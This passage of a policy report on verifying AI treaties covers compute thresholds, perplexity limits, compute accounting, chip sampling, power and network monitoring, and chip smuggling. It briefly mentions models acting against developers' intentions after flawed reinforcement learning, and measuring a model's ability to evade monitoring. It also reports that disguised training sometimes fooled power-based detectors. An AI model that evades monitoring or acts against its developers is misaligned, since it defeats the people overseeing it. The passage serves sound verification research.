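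MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a far higher rate, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, for models released from 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given level of ability shrinks, and it counts the training that follows a model's first, text-predicting stage. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that a few models drove the result. The commenter argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had reached their scores by using enormous amounts of compute inefficiently, which made later models look like dramatic improvements. Without those two models, the commenter expected a figure close to the earlier estimates.

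The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a treaty negotiator needs to know how soon runs below the threshold will reach a level of ability that only the largest runs can reach today. If the first model to reach that level was wasteful, the gap closes faster, and the higher figure is the relevant one. Even under the moderate estimates, an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 in two years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 3 × 10^24 if it falls sixfold.

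Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithmic improvements help much only at large scale, so small training runs may benefit less than large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many real improvements are like this, progress measured at the frontier overstates how fast runs near MIRI's monitoring threshold are becoming dangerous, and a low threshold would stay useful for longer than the headline rates imply.

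Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest sign that the 10^26 threshold is out of date. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better methods rather than more compute. He argued that relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation. The lower threshold Anthropic recommends would probably bring more of its own models under regulation. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the change to affect it more than most.

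A threshold on training compute also misses the compute used afterwards. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so their results depend partly on how much compute the user gives them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that no model completed that task until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens. With a lower limit, the same model would have seemed less capable. Plutonium has no equivalent, since using more electricity does not make 8 kg of it more dangerous.

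### Compute as a warning sign

These problems have led some people to doubt that treaties based on compute can work. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for such treaties. Some plans for slowing AI would let researchers publish better methods openly, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners thought, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as its designers hoped.

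Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities take. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, but its strongest may have used several times as much compute. Nesov guessed that even with the newest methods, matching Claude Fable 5, the first of that strongest line, would take about 10^26 operations. If so, the threshold works for now, but by a thin margin.

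Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, accepts that governments may be unable to monitor all the relevant chips if dangerous models need little enough compute. But researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods, so limiting compute may also slow the progress that undermines the limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link, with investment in compute feeding progress in algorithms. The model assumes that software improvements cannot sustain themselves without more compute. McCandlish worries that they could, and expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

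Inspectors can also still count compute, as the UN board argued. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and they expect agreements may later have to cover what happens after the main training run. Inspectors can use such a threshold to decide where to look, but falling below it does not show that a model is safe. The threshold also needs a review date, because an AI treaty could not keep its thresholds unchanged for decades, the way the IAEA has kept its significant quantities. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

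### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure of some of the progress that a count of operations misses. Perplexity measures how well a model has learned to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage.

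The measurement uses text that was not in the model's training data. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss for that token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so confident correct predictions produce a loss near zero. The pretraining loss is the average over the whole text. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

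Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. A company that found a more efficient way to pretrain would reach the limit with fewer operations. This corrects the main fault of a compute threshold, which counts operations without regard to how efficiently they are used.

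OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its internal collection. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the test text is small.

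Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that such a limit ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

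OpenAI's own data support this objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before. The speedup came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. A company that tracked only perplexity in that period would have seen almost no progress.

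Kaplan's second objection is that a company could very easily manipulate the number by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions a further concern from Anthropic that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

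A cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress if leading companies' private models behaved like open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the ability of open-weight models at a constant perplexity rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that this result would carry over to private models, particularly if a cap left companies with no other way to improve them.

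Perplexity is hard to use for verification. Scores depend on the test text and on how each company splits text into tokens, so Mowshowitz expects them to be hard to compare between companies. A government could count a rival's chips without access to its models, but to check a model's perplexity it would need access to that model at the end of pretraining, and a way to be sure it was the right one. Perplexity would therefore work better in an agreement between companies that already admit auditors than in one between hostile states. Kaplan would track perplexity alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

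### How soon is soon enough

The IAEA's time limits are based on the weeks or months a state would need to turn stolen material into weapon parts. A trained model, by contrast, is ready to use when training ends, and whoever holds the file can make any number of copies. If inspectors learn of a forbidden training run a month after it finished, they cannot get the model back, but they can identify the culprit and governments can impose penalties. The prospect of that may deter others.

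A useful warning has to come before or during the run. MIRI's draft treaty therefore requires a state to report every run above 10^22 operations before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. A low monitoring threshold also leaves more time to respond to an undeclared run. At a steady pace, a run that ends at the banned level of 10^24 operations crosses 10^22 after 1% of its duration.

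The draft doesn't specify how quickly inspectors should discover an undeclared run, or with what probability. Its deadlines concern chips. States would have 120 days to register their clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The EU's two-week notification deadline and the fortnightly reports that Dean and Larsen suggest also govern reporting, and no source derives these intervals from the length of a training run.

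Something like a conversion time might exist after training, because using a model on a large scale takes many chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's file inside one data centre, which inspectors could watch closely. That would help with a declared model but do little about a copy that had already left. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and Kaplan thinks the measures of ability could work alongside it. The wait would give inspectors time that the technology does not, if the company had declared the model.

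## Checking declared compute and training runs

Inspectors who doubt a declaration about plutonium can weigh the drum that holds it. They can't check an AI company's claim that it spent a fifth of last month's compute on research this way, because used compute leaves no material to weigh. Researchers have published two methods for checking such claims. One is to account for every chip-hour, so that the declared uses have to add up to everything the company's chips could have done. The other is to pick chips or pieces of work at random and examine them closely enough to expose a false declaration.

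### Accounting for every chip-hour

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that AI companies regularly publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to slow down and argues that nearly every way of doing so, short of switching off the chips, depends on such accounts. For example, a company might promise to wait before its own researchers use a new model, but the promise means little if the company can run the model on chips that no auditor watches. Auditors therefore have to confirm both that the compute they can see is used as claimed and that the company is using no other compute.

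Dean and Larsen set out a procedure a week later. The company first records every workload in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type, time, and the person or account responsible. Research entries also list the code, the datasets and any further jobs the workload started, since AI agents can now start their own jobs. Entries for customer use list the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the results. They also include the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep it.

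Staff then convert hours on different chips into a single unit, such as the H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty, and separate workloads that advance capabilities from those that do not. AI classifiers do part of the sorting and people do the rest. Capabilities work covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with either. It also includes safety work that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the category precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot gain much capability from work outside it.

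The company also has to estimate its idle compute, meaning spare chips, chips out of service and new racks not yet in use. In one invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, and 4% each for other research and for programs that monitor for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the company then trains on. In a second example, a company that is slowing down uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

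The company publishes these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error rate. It also describes about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to their compute, so that outsiders can judge whether it sorted projects correctly. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that companies maintain under California's SB 53, then move to financial filings or direct regulation. Executives could still lie, or others could conspire without their knowledge, but Dean and Larsen expect a chief executive who is liable for the figures to check them more carefully.

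In the last step, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen judge this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. The company writes the records and sorts the workloads itself, so an auditor who relies on them could miss work that the company mislabelled or did elsewhere. Dean and Larsen argue that further auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even under heavy pressure.

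The 6% is a projection of what those measures could achieve, not a trial result. If it means six percentage points of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, 30% more than it reported. The margin would also be larger than the 4% that the first example company uses to watch for misuse.

### How the accounts differ from a material balance

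These accounts resemble the material balance at a plutonium plant. Declared uses plus idle time should equal the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Any remainder corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF). Scher and Thiergart say the aim of such "compute accounting" is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run, much as the IAEA would like sigma-MUF to be small compared with 8 kg of plutonium.

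Accounting for compute is easier than accounting for nuclear material in one respect, because inspectors who know how many chips a company has can calculate its total chip-hours almost exactly. All the uncertainty is in how the company divided those hours among different uses. Idle time is the closest equivalent to plutonium stuck in a plant's pipes, because the operator has to estimate it and it leaves no product. But chip-hours can't be stored and counted later, so a later inventory can't correct a mistake in an earlier account.

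Sorting experiments is also difficult because two honest auditors could disagree about whether an experiment advances capabilities. Nuclear accountancy avoids this problem because a kilogram of plutonium is the same whatever its owner intends. If the company's classifiers lean towards calling doubtful work harmless, every report will be biased in the same direction.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board said that inspectors could already check the amount and allocation of compute, or would soon be able to. Dean and Larsen's assessment of their own basic method suggests that this is optimistic for allocation, at least where the company has a reason to cheat. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya expects that totals, such as the number of training operations or the split between training and other uses, will not be enough against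 covert development. Inspectors can also learn little from totals about which models a country is running or for what. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of work.

The two proposals differ partly because they assume different adversaries. Dean and Larsen assume a company that admits an auditor and can be sued. Cankaya assumes a government that is working with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world.

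### Shavit's sampling scheme

An earlier paper, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model it uses as an example, proposed checking individual chips. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's built-in software would pause it briefly, copy the part of the AI model then in its memory, and store a hash of that copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code, and changing the file changes the code.

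The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the model saved during the run. Inspectors would choose chips at random and examine them at the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes stored on it. The developer would then have to produce a transcript that explained each hash.

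Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run, so their task resembles finding one emptied container in a store. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The figures assume Nvidia's H100 chips, working at full speed, and a run spread over a year:

| Operations in the run | Chips the run needs | Inspected per year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspected per year if the owner has 10 million chips |
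|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

For the run of about 10^25 operations on 314 of 100,000 chips, the IAEA's sampling formula gives 731 inspections. Shavit's figure of 771 is a little higher because about 5% of chips would by chance save no copy in a given 30 days. Inspectors would examine about 63 of the 771 chips each month, with only about a 17% chance that the month's sample includes a chip with incriminating evidence, so the 90% chance of detection builds up over the year.

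Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of this size. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would make about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks each, that would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that one person can examine about four chips every working day, which nobody had tried.

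The scheme works much better for large runs than for small ones. To catch runs of 3 × 10^23 operations among 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine a quarter of the chips every year. That is below the 10^24 limit at which MIRI would now ban training. Shavit foresaw that as chips get faster and training methods improve, a run that produces a given ability would occupy fewer chips for less time, so inspectors would have to examine more chips to find it.

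Shavit's 90% guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit. A copy of the model saved before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. An inspectorate that wanted to catch developers earlier could calculate its sample size for a lower limit, but it would need to carry out more inspections.

Some chips would remain outside the system. Many chips already sold lacked the security features needed for the logging. Shavit also knew of no reliable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to be able to exempt some chips. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners opened to inspection.

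### Re-running part of the work

A hash can show that a transcript contains the model found on a chip, but not that the transcript is genuine, since a developer might write a false training history that ends with that model. Inspectors could test the transcript by repeating the training, but a full repeat would take as much compute as the original run.

Shavit borrowed a less compute-intensive test from earlier research known as "proof of learning". The inspector chooses a few pairs of saved copies of the model, with a certain number of training steps between the copies in each pair. Starting from the earlier copy, the inspector repeats those steps with the declared data and compares the result with the later copy. If the difference is below a set limit, the transcript passes.

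The limit on the difference between runs has to be above zero because honest repeats of the same training give slightly different results. Other researchers later produced false transcripts that passed the original version of the test.

Under Shavit's definition, a satisfactory test must accept a genuine transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁. If a forger spends less than a stated amount of compute, the test must accept the false transcript with a probability of at most 1 − δ₂. So δ₁ is the highest tolerable false alarm probability and δ₂ is the lowest acceptable detection probability. Shavit gave neither a value, and left finding a provably secure and practical test to later research.

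That search was still going on two years later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for false code and data among the problems that researchers must solve before states can rely on partial re-running.

### Why identical runs differ

The drift comes from rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on factors such as the type of chip and how many requests the system is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a language model the same input 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

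Karvonen and colleagues designed a test to let customers check that a company is running the model it advertised. The test covers inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. If the checker uses the same random numbers as the company, the choices should match except where rounding changes the result of a close decision. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

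For each token that does not match, the checker calculates how far the company's choice fell below the one the checker would have made. Rounding tends to produce small gaps, while a different model or different settings produce larger ones. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a limit based on runs known to be honest. Checking also takes less chip time than generating the text, because a chip can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

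Companies sometimes save money by storing a model's numbers in a shorter, less precise form. With 300 tokens of text and a false alarm rate of 1%, Karvonen and colleagues' test distinguished a model stored at 4 bits per number from the original almost perfectly. It did less well when the honest runs came from two types of chip. For one model, the honest results then varied so much that the test had trouble detecting a small change in the randomness setting. An inspectorate that accepted many kinds of chip would face the same difficulty as inspectors at a plutonium plant with a large measurement uncertainty (sigma-MUF).

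Engineers can remove much of the variation between repeated runs instead of allowing for it. Karvonen and colleagues report that special software can make repeated runs identical if the model, program and type of chip stay the same. Any mismatch would then need an explanation. But inspectors would need the same equipment as every operator they checked, and operators would have less freedom to change their systems.

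These results are for inference, and training is harder to check. According to Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, researchers increasingly favour dealing with inference first. If inspectors could show that a data centre was doing nothing except running permitted models, they could enforce a complete pause in training without examining any training. Lui accepts that this would be useful but warns against relying on it alone, since methods for checking training itself would allow some training to continue within agreed limits.

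### Six layers

Both accounting and sampling depend on evidence that the operator cannot fake. Baker and colleagues, drawing on published research and 18 interviews with experts, describe six sources of it, which they call layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log their own activity | Rivals may distrust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace older chips |
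| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Sensors outside chips | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate total activity, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and inspectors need a separate trusted cluster |
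| Whistleblowers | Protected programmes encourage staff to report violations | Staff may be few or loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own agencies | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The third layer combines the two approaches. Inspectors would re-run samples to confirm individual entries in the accounts, and use the sensors to confirm that the entries cover everything the chips did.

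Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers, if fully developed, could verify an agreement covering the use of thousands of chips for several months. They describe the layers as largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But as with the estimates of Soviet test yields, combining them gives less assurance if they share a flaw. For example, a government that controls its data centres and can frighten their staff might weaken several layers at once.

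States could fairly quickly set up the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers solve many problems, including how to build the devices, secure them and test them against determined attackers.

### Recording what goes in and out

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a network tap for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The tap would hash all the data passing in and out and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator stored the data. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to put the matching data into a sealed facility, where computers would repeat the declared work and compare the results.

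They illustrate the sampling with 3,200 random checks. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, there is a 96% chance that the checks will include at least one false record. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so inspectors would need no more samples for a very large data centre than for a small one. After sampling a false record, inspectors would still have to tell cheating from rounding to recognise it.

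The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is meant to make it impracticable for a data centre's operator to get the results of undeclared work out unnoticed through the monitored cables, though it would not stop the work itself. Guards and inspections would have to ensure that no other connection existed. The group is also working on taps for the cables inside the data centre, which could record the calculations more directly.

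### Tests on power supply

Power meters are attractive because inspectors can attach them to existing equipment and do not have to trust the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power measurements alone only weakly limit how much hidden work a chip could have done, but that the limit is much tighter if inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

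Other researchers have used electrical measurements to identify the type of work, in some cases by training a program on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work. Two 2026 studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, reached 97% and 98% accuracy this way. When the researchers disguised the training, detection mostly stayed high but fell to 43% in one case. Shoman and Honnold's detector for a simulated enrichment plant had a similar weakness against patterns of loss it had not been trained on.

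Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite method, using a program that learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model, trained it or sat idle. The program judged the recording in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when it flagged three of any five consecutive stretches.

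On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training among declared inference, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for most of that time and ran inference for only 28 minutes, during which there were no false alarms. Because this test was so short, Kimpson could say with 95% confidence only that false alarms during inference would occur less than about six times an hour. Data centres have thousands of chips. If a thousand chips each gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would have to check more than a hundred every hour.

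The monitor's baseline of normal work can also go out of date. When Kimpson recorded the permitted work on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Recording on several days largely solved this. An incomplete or dishonest recording is more serious, because the monitor may then fail to flag forbidden training. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

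Kimpson compares an alarm to what the IAEA calls an anomaly. An alarm means that the chip did something unlike its declared work, which might be forbidden training, an innocent error or an ordinary scientific calculation that the operator forgot to declare. Inspectors would then investigate. The experiment is encouraging evidence that this can work on one chip running one small model. It did not test an operator who adjusted the disguises after studying the detector, and a company with many models and changing demand would have far more permitted work to record.

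### Protecting secrets

Inspectors who re-run training need the model, the data and the code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. To protect these, Shavit proposed a small "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. The developer would first hand over only the hashes of its transcripts. When inspectors selected a transcript, the developer would load the real files into the cluster. The cluster would confirm that the files matched the hashes, repeat the chosen steps and report only whether the transcript had passed.

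Both sides have to trust that cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The operator fears that hidden circuits will leak its model, and the inspector fears that they will make a false result look valid. Cankaya's working paper tries to avoid the need for any chip that both sides trust. Each side would repeat the important calculations on its own hardware and compare the answers, with guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

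The network tap uses the same idea. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. This comes close to the "filterability" that Daley wanted, because the inspected side can check what the inspectors receive. It would not stop inspectors from learning something from the pattern of results over time.

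Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the sealed room, because they let one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Current versions are far too slow for large language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving a single 2,000-token answer from one fairly small model would take about 41 days. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a fallback in case they improve.

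Protection also costs money. Each saved copy of a model may take up terabytes, and the developer has to keep the copies until inspectors have finished with them. Shavit thought companies would accept an extra cost of 1% much more readily than 20%. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth.

### No agreed standard

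Nobody has published a detection or false alarm standard for AI compute comparable to those the IAEA adopted in the 1970s. Researchers chose the existing figures for their own calculations and tests. Shavit's 90% and 30 days were working assumptions. Karvonen and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson set the limit to flag 5% of the stretches in a calibration recording. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish an error rate, but they propose no maximum.

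A standard would have to tie the allowed error rate to the size of training run it is meant to detect. By Shavit's figures, 4,030 H100s running at full speed for a year could complete a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If a company with 100,000 H100s could hide 6% of its compute, that would equal the output of 6,000 chips, more than enough to pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations within a year. A company with ten times as many chips could hide ten times as much compute at the same percentage, just as a 1% measurement error can hide more plutonium at a larger plant.

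Cankaya asks readers of the working paper what scale of cheating would matter, and whether defeating a slowdown would take one hidden run or several. The paper suggests that a government that must keep its cheating secret will hold back if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, is greater than what it expects to gain. Inspectors would therefore not have to find every violation. But the calculation requires an estimate of the gain, which would be at least as hard to make for AI as it was for secret nuclear tests.

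Inspectors would also need rules for false alarms. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 10,000 alarms for every million. A mismatch might come from a software fault or from a cosmic ray that changed one digit in a chip's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but a cheat could blame a malfunction if they routinely excused mismatches. Cankaya wants both sides to find the common causes of false alarms in advance and to agree on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that always ends in a finding of either error or bad faith.

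Reaching such a finding could be harder than it was at Tokai or Thorp, where people could search the plant for the missing material. An inspector with an unexplained reading from a chip has only the stored data and whatever the operator is willing to re-run.

Few people work on these problems. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties, and describes the field as tiny and short of money. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss re-running, sensors and zero-knowledge proofs (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*).

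*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's survey from December, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to use. If governments agreed to pause training now, David expects they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off much more easily than they can confirm that it is doing only permitted work. David thinks the tools would mainly help by letting the data centres switch back on.

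## Finding undeclared chips and training runs

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off only if they know it exists. Checks on declared work start from the owner's list of chips, which may be incomplete. Iraq, for example, kept its declared uranium in order while it ran a secret enrichment programme. Baker and colleagues therefore divide completeness for AI into two tasks: accounting for everything the known data centres did, and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered among smaller sites. Researchers have proposed two approaches to the second task. One is to count chips as they leave the factory and ask where they went, and the other is to look for the buildings that house them.

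### Counting from the factory

The factory count is a material balance drawn around the whole world:

unlocated chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips located

Chips suit material accountancy better than plutonium does because they can be counted individually, so complete records should account for every one. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because they expect covert sites to be hard to detect.

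No outsider has complete records of AI chips, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of these were running. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, lorries and unfinished data centres, where an inspector would have had to find them.

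Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, relies on company revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. It covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel in a total, but a wrong price assumption would push many estimates in the same direction.

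Customs records show roughly where the chips went. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Individual sites are much harder to find. Epoch AI says its databases of located clusters cover only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Most of the rest is unpublished rather than secret, since cloud companies know where their chips are but don't release a list. To account for all the chips, inspectors would need the owners' records as well as the manufacturers'.

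A factory can also count its chips correctly but have inaccurate records of who holds them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's records would have listed those chips under other customers' names.

According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold. A register that recorded new chips as they left the factory would cover most of the world's AI compute within about a year, even if nobody traced the older chips.

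### How many chips have gone astray

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved chips there. This smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips can leave the declared supply chain and how well outsiders can count them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock. An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security was 140,000 chips for 2024 alone (20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's whole supply, including chips its companies rent abroad, at 2.8 million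 H100-equivalents (1.8 to 4.8 million).

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling into China. For the first, it added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then allowed for chips that bypassed those sellers. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Both methods draw on some of the same cases and reporting, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

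The largest unknown in Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the 25%, since nobody has measured the figure for chips. The IAEA chooses a detection probability and then plans enough inspections to reach it, whereas Epoch AI had to guess the probability afterwards. Its estimate depends heavily on that guess.

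Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and one of them, involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, is disputed. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

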